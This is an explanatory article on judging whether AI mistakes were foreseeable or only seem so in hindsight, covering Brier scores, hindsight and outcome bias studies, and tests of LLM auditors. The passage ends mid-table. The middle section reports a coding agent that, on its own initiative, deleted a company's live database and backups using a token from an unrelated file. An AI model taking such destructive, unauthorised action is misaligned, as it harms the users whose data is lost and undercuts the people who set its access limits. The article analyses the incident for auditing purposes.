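# How to tell whether an AI mistake was foreseeable or only looks so in hindsight

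## What does it mean for an AI mistake to be foreseeable?

An AI system's mistake is foreseeable if someone could have expected it, or guarded against it, using what was knowable before the result came in. When a forecast, diagnosis or action turns out badly, an auditor may have to decide whether the system, or the people behind it, did anything wrong. The auditor usually knows the result by then, and knowing a result tends to make it seem obvious. Psychologists have measured this effect since the 1970s, and judges have argued about foreseeability since at least 1850. Forecasting is a good place to start because forecasts can be scored.

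Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 90% chance that a satellite will launch by the end of the month, and the launch slips. The usual measure for such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. This forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Brier (1950) proposed the original version for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. That version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and the same forecast would score 1.62.

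A score of 0.81 doesn't by itself show that the launch forecast was a mistake. A forecaster who correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance should expect one of them not to happen, and that miss scores 0.81. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports much better averages, between about 0.09 and 0.13, for agents built on the model GPT-5.4 and tested on live questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. But averages that good can still include single misses as large as 0.81.

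An ex ante judgement of the forecast uses only what could be known before the outcome, while an ex post judgement also uses the outcome itself. The ex ante judgement is based on the information set, which is everything the system had, or could have obtained with reasonable effort, when it acted. If the system could search the news, the set includes a story about a faulty valve from the day before the forecast, but not the press conference that announced the delay.

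Two biases make it harder for auditors to judge a decision only by what was known when it was made. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see it as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, differently depending on how it turned out. In a case from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of the people who have it, and the patient dies. An auditor who now thinks the risk must have been more like 30% shows hindsight bias. An auditor who accepts the 8% figure but rates the decision lower because the patient died shows outcome bias, as the students in the study did.

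Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is still evidence about the quality of a decision when an auditor doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If the auditor has heard only that a space shuttle was lost, a bad decision is a reasonable first guess. The outcome becomes weaker evidence as the auditor learns what the decision maker knew, and once the auditor knows all of it, the outcome should not affect the judgment of that one decision.

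### Avoidable error and chance

Call the stated probability p, and let q be the best probability obtainable from the information set. The event happens with probability q, and then the score is (1 − p)². It fails to happen with probability 1 − q, and then the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The avoidable error is (p − q)², which is zero if the forecaster says q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is error due to chance, and no choice of p changes it. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove a general version of this decomposition for a family of scoring rules. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the two terms "epistemic loss" and "irreducible loss".

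If the best obtainable probability for the launch was 80%, the forecaster who said 90% had an expected score of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Nearly all of that is chance. Other values of q give very different pictures of the same forecast:

| Best obtainable probability q | Avoidable error (0.9 − q)² | Chance q(1 − q) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
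| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The auditor of the failed launch sees the same squared error in every row, 0.81 for a forecast of 0.9. Hindsight bias distorts the auditor's estimate of q, the probability that the evidence supported at the time. If q should be 0.8 but the auditor, knowing that the launch slipped, puts it at 0.5, the auditor will report an avoidable error of 0.16 instead of 0.01.

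Even an auditor with the right q can misjudge a forecast by looking only at the miss. On the failed launch, an 80% forecast would have scored 0.64, which is 0.17 better than the 90% forecast's 0.81. When a launch goes ahead, the 80% forecast scores 0.04 and the 90% forecast scores 0.01, so the 80% forecast does worse by 0.03. Launches like this go ahead four times in five, so the 80% forecast is better by only 0.01 on average. An auditor who looks only at failures sees a gap seventeen times that size, which is one problem with auditing only a system's worst forecasts.

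### Nobody observes q

Auditors could settle most disputes with the algebra if they could look up q, but they can't, because the launch either happens once or doesn't happen. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper that began the experimental study of hindsight, Fischhoff (2003) asks who could refute a person who put the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%. Since no such war happened, the only figure we can rule out is 100%.

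People can measure only an average. The usual workaround, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains, is to put the case in a class with many members and use the share of the class in which the event happened. Choosing the class is difficult because the satellite launch could be grouped with all launches by the same company, all first flights of a new rocket, or all launches in hurricane season, and each class may give a different number. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls this the problem of the reference class, its standard name, and notes that for some theories of probability it is a problem about whether a single true q exists at all. An auditor doesn't need to settle that question if the verdict stays the same from one sensible class to another.

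So every audit method estimates q indirectly. An auditor can rebuild the evidence as it stood, ask reviewers who do not know the outcome, or look at what other competent forecasters said at the time. With many forecasts, the auditor can also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If events that a system puts at 90% happen only 70% of the time, some of its error was avoidable, though calibration does not identify which misses were. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models lean consistently one way when asked whether a scientific advance is feasible, with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaning toward yes and most others toward no. The models were also overconfident and tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. Developers can find and correct a consistent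 lean.

A well-calibrated system can still make foreseeable mistakes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one where the event happens 90% of the time and one where it happens 10% of the time. A system that ignores the difference and always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in half of all cases. Its expected Brier score is 0.25. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would still have an expected score of 0.09 because of chance, but the other 0.16 comes from ignoring the difference.

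Whether that 0.16 was avoidable depends on what information counts as available. It was avoidable if the system could have told the cases apart with reasonable effort, and due to chance if nobody could have. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that error is "irreducible" only relative to some body of information, and auditors who disagree about a failure often disagree about what belongs in that body.

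Comparing an AI's forecasts with market prices can help show whether its errors were foreseeable. In results from Cao and colleagues, the best GPT-5.4 agent scored 0.095 on Polymarket's stock questions and 0.252 on its sports questions. On sports, it did slightly worse than a forecaster who says 50% to everything, who would score 0.25. The market's own prices scored 0.254 on the same sports questions, which suggests that most of the agent's sports error was chance, given what was public. It isn't proof, because the agent and the market may have missed the same things.

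### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls an error foreseeable may mean that the bad outcome was likely, that it was possible enough to guard against, that the information needed to predict it was obtainable, or that a better procedure was available. The term is so broad that Owen (2009), in *Figuring Foreseeability*, quotes the complaint that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing". Auditors can learn more if they specify which of these claims they are testing.

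If q was 0.8, the slip had a 20% chance of happening, so the claim that it was likely is false. Hindsight makes this the easiest of the four claims to believe.

Whether the outcome was worth guarding against is a separate question, because it depends on the stakes as well as the odds. American negligence law has a formula for this. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) traces it from a 1947 shipping case into the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a standard summary of the law on civil wrongs. A precaution is required when its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L, with P and L judged as a reasonable person would have judged them beforehand. For example, if a clean-up command has a one in a thousand chance of wiping a database worth $2 million, and a confirmation step costs $50, then P × L is $2,000 and the step is required,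 even though the command would have done no harm without it 999 times in 1,000.

The Brier score doesn't help with such a case. A forecaster who correctly put the chance of the wipe at 0.1% will still score 0.998 on the day it happens, when the worst possible score is 1. The mistake was running the command without the confirmation step. Conversely, it can be reasonable to accept a much larger risk. The bypass patient faced an 8% risk of death but stood to gain relief from pain and five years of life expectancy, so a physician could reasonably accept that risk.

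A mistake can also be foreseeable from information that the system lacked but could have had. Suppose that the story about the faulty valve was online, and that anyone who read it would have put the probability of the launch at 30%. The forecast then belongs in the bottom row of the table, with an avoidable error of 0.36, even though the system never opened the page. Similarly, in law, Zipursky notes that under the Restatement the risk need not have actually been foreseen, and that reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how large it is. This applies only to information that the system could have obtained with reasonable effort. A search takes little effort, but a forecaster could never have inspected the rocket.

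A system can also have all the information and handle it badly. Cao and colleagues compared an ordinary search agent, which gathers evidence and then gives a probability, with an agent that follows a stricter procedure. The stricter agent computes a starting probability from a quantitative model, then multiplies the odds by a stated factor for each further piece of evidence. With GPT-5.4 in both agents, the stricter procedure cut the average Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on Kalshi. At least that much of the ordinary agent's error was avoidable with the same model. The stricter procedure also guides the search, so part of the gain may come from better information. A better procedure shows that a mistake was avoidable only if someone could have used that procedure at the time.

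### Foreseeable by whom

All four claims leave out who must foresee the mistake. The Restatement is wary of foreseeability as a test, partly because of uncertainty about "what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time" (quoted in Zipursky). With an AI system there are at least three candidates: the model at run time, the team that chose its tools and data, and the organisation that deployed it. Each has its own information, and so its own q.

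*Acting with AI* (2026) observes that a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce in response to a new input, and that a user cannot predict which sequence of tools an agent will use to carry out a vague instruction. The developer can still know that a certain kind of failure will occur at some rate. The paper accepts that this knowledge is enough to establish some duty of care, but argues that it does not show how to divide the fault.

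Some harms are visible to an AI's developer but not to its user. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) discusses harms that build up slowly over a user's long relationship with an AI assistant. Each exchange looks unremarkable to the user, but the developer is in a position to monitor for the pattern. The paper concludes that developers have an obligation to know, and that a developer who could detect such a pattern and does not is in breach even if the harm was not preventable. An audit of foreseeability doesn't need to go that far. It only needs to include in the developer's information set what the developer's own monitoring would have shown at reasonable cost. A deployer's information set likewise includes whatever the system reported about itself. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that confidence scores and logged warnings can be evidence of what a reasonable user of the tool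 would have foreseen.

An incident from April 2026 shows how the answers can differ. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their businesses. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its volume-level backups with a single API call to Railway, which hosted both. By his account, the agent acted on its own initiative, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task.

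Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something else. He adds that agents often fail to distinguish a live system from a test copy when the interface treats the two alike. The agent may therefore not have recognized how much would be lost. But it had no instruction to use a destructive command, and it could easily have asked the user first. The loss was foreseeable in the sense that it was worth guarding against, whether or not it was likely.

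The people who built the tools had better information. According to Railway's statement in Tom's Hardware, deletions through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletions through its programming interface were immediate and final. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the programming interface, and PocketOS got its data back. A repair made after an accident is weak evidence of what people should have foreseen. The dashboard's window is stronger evidence because it shows that Railway already had a safeguard against mistaken deletions and had left it off the route that software agents use.

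Crane says PocketOS, which deployed the agent, did not know the token could delete volumes. If checking the token's permissions would have revealed this, the company could have foreseen the danger. If nothing available to customers disclosed it, the company could still have foreseen that an agent with access to its files might misuse a credential, but not that this credential could erase the database.

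## How much does knowing the outcome change people's judgement of a past decision?

Everyone who judges the PocketOS incident already knows that the agent deleted the database. Fischhoff's 1975 experiments measured how much such knowledge changes a judgement. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One passage described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in their own mountains, and the older British commanders had learned war on the plains. The other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

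For each event, Fischhoff split the students at random into five groups. One group read the passage and nothing else. Each of the other four groups read one extra sentence that gave an ending, and each got a different ending, so three of the four groups believed something false. Everyone then divided 100% among the four outcomes. These are the average probabilities for the war:

| Outcome | Students who heard no ending | Students who heard this ending |
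|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but the false endings also gained 15 to 17 percentage points each. Fischhoff ran two of the four passages twice with different students, which gave him 24 comparisons. The reported ending got a higher average probability in all 24, by 3.6 to 23.4 points, with a mean of 10.8. Only 2.1% of students who were told an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

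Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who were told that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while students who were told no outcome rated it at 4.28. Similarly, an auditor who reads an agent's log after a failure may judge a warning in it to be more relevant than they would have without knowing about the failure.

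Fischhoff had only asked how likely the outcome was, so students who knew the ending might have had good reason to revise the probability. In a second experiment, he therefore gave 80 new students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. An auditor who must judge a decision by what was known when it was made has a similar task. The students still rated the probability of the reported endings 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had heard none. In a third experiment, 94 students predicted the answers of other students who did not know the ending. Those who had heard an ending predicted answers 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't.

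Psychologists measure hindsight bias by the gap between the probabilities given by people who know the outcome and by people who don't. The gap varied a lot from story to story. Students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who didn't know about it. For one of the endings to a therapy case, the figures were 52.8% and 34.4%.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

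Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of several hundred papers, argue that researchers had been treating three different things as one.

Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier prediction. Researchers measure it by recording a person's prediction and asking them to recall it after the outcome. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth did this with President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people estimated the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't.

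Inevitability is the belief that, in the circumstances, the event had to happen. Foreseeability, as Roese and Vohs use the word, is the feeling that one could have predicted the event oneself. That feeling is different from the foreseeability that an audit tries to establish, though an auditor can easily mistake one for the other. An outside auditor usually made no forecast to misremember, but the developers whom the auditor interviews may well have made one. Roese and Vohs admit that the evidence for separating inevitability, foreseeability and misremembered forecasts is still sparse.

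People make sense of an outcome by finding a causal story for it, and the better the story, the stronger their hindsight bias. Even a surprising outcome can seem inevitable once someone has explained it. Imagining a different result tends to weaken the bias, but imagining a different result together with a satisfying cause ("if she had trained harder, she would have won") tends to strengthen it, because the cause also explains what did happen. The purpose of a root-cause analysis is to find explanations of this kind, such as "if the agent had asked for confirmation, the database would have survived", so writing an incident report may strengthen hindsight bias.

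Self-interest may weaken hindsight bias in some people and strengthen it in others. Some studies find less hindsight bias after a failure and others find more. One explanation that Roese and Vohs discuss is that people who were in charge say they never could have seen the failure coming, while bystanders say they knew it all along. If that's right, a developer and an outside critic will disagree about the same failure even when both are sincere.

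### How large is the effect?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found effects of similar size. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgement. If the groups are of equal size, that converts to a d of about 0.35, where d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found a d of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42.

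If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't know it. Without any bias, the figure would be 50%. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham call the effect small and think researchers may have worried too much about it. They estimate that the bias would change the decisions of as few as 0% of people and at most 7% to 27%, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome.

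Both meta-analyses found larger effects for "almanac" questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A review of an AI failure concerns a real case with a bad outcome, so the average of 0.39 may overstate the shift in probabilities in such a review. It's less clear whether expertise reduces the bias. According to Roese and Vohs, the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise with less bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more tightly, found no relation.

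Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful attempt by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect size (d) of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference, and the pooled d across all comparisons was only 0.12. The atlas also lists a failed attempt by Pinto in 2024, but its summary matches Seda and colleagues' almost word for word, so the two may describe the same data.

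One failure to find the effect, in a sample of 431, doesn't outweigh two meta-analyses and a study that found it in a sample twice the size. But the failure fits the uneven results in Fischhoff's tables, where the effect nearly vanished for some stories. An auditor can expect some hindsight bias on average, but can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from a particular verdict.

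### Verdicts on doctors and on a city

Auditors usually have to give a verdict on conduct as well as a probability, and the effects on verdicts look larger.

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician who chose the bypass operation with an 8% death rate got an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure. The students saw both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which would have shrunk the difference.

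Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses and showed each person only one ending, as an auditor would normally see it. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). After a death, people on average still thought the decision was correct, but much less firmly than after a success.

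The two studies differ on whether people think the outcome should affect their judgement. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, though their ratings showed the bias anyway. In the replication, most people said the outcome should count, with average answers above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Only 44 participants said it shouldn't, and they too rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96. So an organisation can't assume its reviewers already agree that a decision must be judged on what was known at the time.

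Specialists reviewing their own field show the effect too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs.

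Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested the effect of hindsight on a legal judgement. Participants considered whether a city should pay bridge tenders to staff a drawbridge through the winter as a precaution against flooding. Some judged beforehand, as if at an administrative hearing, and others judged as jurors after a flood had damaged someone's property. According to Temple Law School's commentary on the experiment, *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of those judging beforehand said the city should hire the tenders, while 56.9% of those judging afterwards said it should have. Some of the gap may come from the setting, because a trial involves an injured person and a planning hearing doesn't.

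### Warnings, incentives and considering the opposite

The simplest remedy, telling people about the bias and asking them to resist it, doesn't seem to work. Fischhoff's students could not ignore the endings when he asked them to. Kamin and Rachlinski gave one group of jurors instructions meant to counter hindsight, and those jurors judged the city much as the others did. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

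There is less evidence about incentives. The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber reported in 1989 that better-informed people could not set aside what they knew even when doing so was in their interest. Letting them trade in a market cut the error by about half. This suggests that lack of effort is not the main cause, and that paying an auditor to be careful would leave much of the error in place.

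The exercise with the best record for reducing hindsight bias is "consider the opposite", in which people explain how some other outcome could have come about. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses was correct. Some first had to give one reason why each possible diagnosis might have been true. Those physicians showed less hindsight bias, but still some.

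Thinking of other ways things could have gone can backfire. In several studies, people who had to think of two showed less hindsight bias, but people who had to think of ten showed more. They seem to have taken the difficulty of coming up with ten as a sign that nothing else could really have happened. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three.

Roese and Vohs call considering other plausible outcomes a consistently effective way to reduce hindsight bias. A meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than studies that didn't try. The two findings may be compatible, because the meta-analysis pooled useless warnings with more promising exercises and compared different studies with one another, so it could have missed one technique that works. Still, an audit procedure shouldn't depend on this exercise. Listing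 a few other plausible outcomes takes little time, but an organisation that needs more protection would have to change what the auditor sees, for instance by hiding the outcome.

### When a bad outcome is evidence

The outcome should sometimes change a judgement, although all of this assumes that it shouldn't. Baron and Hershey point out that the outcome is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision maker knew. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have never worked out systematically when an outcome is evidence about the earlier probability or about the quality of a decision.

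Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose a company's AI agent has wiped a customer's data, and before hearing about it an auditor would have put the chance that the company was careless at 20%. Suppose also that careful companies have such a loss in 1% of years and careless ones in 3%. Then

P(careless | loss) = (0.2 × 0.03) / (0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.006 / 0.014 ≈ 0.43

One bad outcome should more than double the auditor's suspicion, from 20% to 43%. The company is still more likely to have been careful than careless, so the loss alone doesn't justify a finding against it. A year without a loss should lower the suspicion only to 19.7%, since careless companies also get through most years safely.

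The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two failure rates, here 3 to 1, and that ratio depends on what the auditor doesn't know. Suppose the auditor has the agent's logs, the access rules and the test results, and any carelessness still hidden could have raised the yearly risk only from 1% to 1.2%. A 20% suspicion of carelessness should then rise to just 23% after the loss. If the record is complete, the ratio is 1 and the loss shouldn't change the auditor's suspicion.

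People can also learn from an outcome what to expect in the future without changing their judgement of the past. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge can reasonably expect them to win more than half of future wars like these. But someone who had seen only the first four was right to put their chance of winning the fifth at 50%.

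Baron and Hershey built one set of cases in which the outcome gave people no good reason to change their judgement of the decision. In one case, a man chooses an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. Participants knew that a fair roulette wheel settled the result and that the man had no more relevant information than they did. Careful people are no more likely than careless ones to win at roulette, so the ratio is exactly 1. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants still rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. Over four such pairs, the average gap was 9.9 points. When the man turned the gamble down, they rated him about 5 points higher if it would have lost than if it would have won.

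Fischhoff's third experiment mostly rules out the same defence for probability judgements. Students had to predict what others would say after reading the same passage, so nobody had hidden information for the ending to reveal. The true ending could still have been a hint about how sensible readers would interpret the passage, but if the hint were reliable, students who heard it should have predicted the others' answers about correctly. By Fischhoff's tables, they predicted an average of 34% for the four true endings, while students who had heard no ending predicted 25%, the same as blind guessing among four options. Four stories aren't many, but they show no sign that the true ending was a useful hint.

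The experiments that most resemble real audits are less able to separate bias from reasonable inference. A case summary leaves out much of what happened in the operating theatre, and an anaesthetist might fairly take a permanent injury as a sign of some lapse that the summary doesn't mention. A juror might fairly suspect that a city which flooded had underestimated its river. Yes-or-no verdicts also magnify small shifts, since a modest and reasonable update can change the verdict of everyone who was close to undecided. The 31 points in Caplan and colleagues' study and the 33 in Kamin and Rachlinski's therefore mix bias with some legitimate inference, and the results don't show how much of each. An auditor who wants to count an outcome against a system should be able to name the missing fact that the outcome is supposed to reveal, and then look for that fact in the logs.

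## Do AI models used as auditors have the same bias?

Companies run far more AI agents than people can check by hand, so they increasingly use a second language model as an auditor. This model auditor reads the record of each run, decides whether the agent succeeded and, if it failed, explains why. It often has the result before it starts. ReasoningBank, a published method for letting agents learn from their own runs, uses different instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model receives a statement that the agent failed and an instruction to work out why. A model that sorts a system's worst errors by cause also has the outcome in advance, because its list contains only errors.

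Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome when he asked them to. Some current models seem able to, at least in simple tests, but the results vary a lot between models and depend on how the request is worded.

### Early results

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested four language models with an experiment that Kneer and Skoczeń had run on people. The experiment tests how we judge cases such as two equally drunk drivers, one of whom hits a pedestrian while the other gets home safely. Each model first estimated how likely the harm was. It then learned whether the harm had happened and gave six ratings, including the probability of harm, the person's negligence and the punishment they deserved.

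People's ratings differed between the two endings by a d of at most 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all six ratings differed between the endings, with a d between 1.43 and 5.97. Gemini Pro, the fourth model, gave only 28 usable answers out of 100.

The models' effects look larger partly because d is measured in standard deviations, and the models' answers varied much less than people's (an average standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 1.62). If a model shifted as far as people did, its d would be about 1.8 times as large, or roughly 1.5 instead of 0.83. This difference in spread could explain the smallest of the models' effects, but not a d of 5.97.

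Almeida and colleagues also showed the models both endings together, which greatly reduces the effect in people. GPT-4 then put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 of its valid answers, and its negligence ratings no longer differed significantly between endings. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. With Claude 2.1, the ending's effect on negligence ratings fell from 5.77 to 1.73, but its effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. With Llama 2, most of the effects grew. Showing an auditor the ending that didn't happen is similar to the "consider the opposite" exercise, and these results suggest that it can reduce the bias in one model and increase it in another.

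*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 test cases for each bias. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum, the average for hindsight bias was 0.33, while choosing answers at random scored 0.01. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.53 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17. The test counts a model as biased if its estimate moves toward a true value it has been told, so it doesn't measure how models judge anyone's conduct.

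Other general bias tests are less useful here. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, but not for hindsight bias. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a hindsight scale but averages it with other scales.

### Asking a model to set the outcome aside

The models in those early experiments are now two or more years old. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) ran a close variant of Fischhoff's second experiment on current models, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible sequels. In separate conversations, a model either estimated the probability of a sequel without knowing what happened, or was told that the sequel had happened and had to reconstruct its prediction "from the situation alone".

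Jhang ran the main test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting. All of them gave slightly lower probabilities to outcomes when told they had happened than when they weren't told what happened. The gap for Gemini was at least 0.3 points on the low setting and at least 2.4 points on the high one, and the gaps for the other two models fell in between. Fischhoff's students gave probabilities 9.2 points higher when they knew the outcome.

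The models may have overcorrected, though Jhang doesn't identify a cause and notes that their training data could have included these public test items. An AI auditor that overcorrects would be a little too lenient, because it would treat outcomes as less predictable than they were.

Jhang also left out the request to ignore the outcome but still asked what the model would have predicted. The answers rose by 3.93 points for Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 for Gemini on the high setting. The earlier answers were below the foresight level, so these rises alone don't show that either model ended up above it. When Jhang asked Gemini on the high setting for five weighted estimates instead of one, its after-the-fact answers rose by about 4.5 points relative to its foresight answers. An organisation could therefore shift its model auditor's probabilities by several points by rewording the prompt.

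An auditor usually has to set aside much more than one sentence about what happened next. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura et al., 2026) examines how models' judgements change when they see a patient's complete timeline, including later data. According to Jhang, the judgements shifted in ways consistent with hindsight. Such a shift isn't always a mistake, because a later blood test can be real evidence of what was wrong with the patient earlier. It is a mistake if the model's task is to judge what the doctors should have concluded before the test.

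### Lessons from good and bad luck

A model auditor may also have to advise an agent on what to do differently next time. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether chance outcomes distort that advice. Each of the 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting a night's sales records, had two tools that do the same job at the same cost, and a log of how reliable each tool had been. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60%).

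Suppose an agent picks the better tool and it fails because a server is briefly unavailable. Including that failure, the tool has succeeded in 202 of 241 runs, still 84%, so the agent should pick it again. Nakayashiki built every task so that no single new result could change which tool was better.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools. Each choice of tool came in two versions, one ending in success and one in failure, so the outcome revealed nothing about the quality of the choice.
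2. A model read the run and wrote a lesson from it, following ReasoningBank's instruction for that outcome.
3. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. The note was either the lesson, the lesson from the version with the opposite outcome, or an irrelevant fact.

Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. After a chance failure of the better tool, models that were given a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when models saw the same log with either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success.

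Some of that 11.6% could be a reaction to the failure itself rather than to the lesson. To remove that part, Nakayashiki compared these rates with those after the better tool had succeeded, when models chose the worse tool about 0.1% of the time with either the matching lesson or the irrelevant note. The net effect of the lesson was therefore

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6. The lesson needed a reported failure to have this effect. When models read the same lesson after a success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

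Some of these choices may have been reasonable. In the half of the tasks where the log had no information on whether failures were independent, the net effect was 18.1 points. A model without that information can reasonably suspect that a tool which has just failed is still broken. In the other half, where failures were described as independent one-off events, the net effect was 4.2 points. This smaller effect is a clearer sign of error, because the models had been told that a failure didn't affect the next run.

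The average also combines very different results from different models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the four conditions used to calculate the 11.2-point figure. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The other six models account for most of the average.

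Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instruction. One added a short note telling the writer to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound on that basis. The other used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of runs in which models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

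| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson with "judge by what was known" | Lesson from neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
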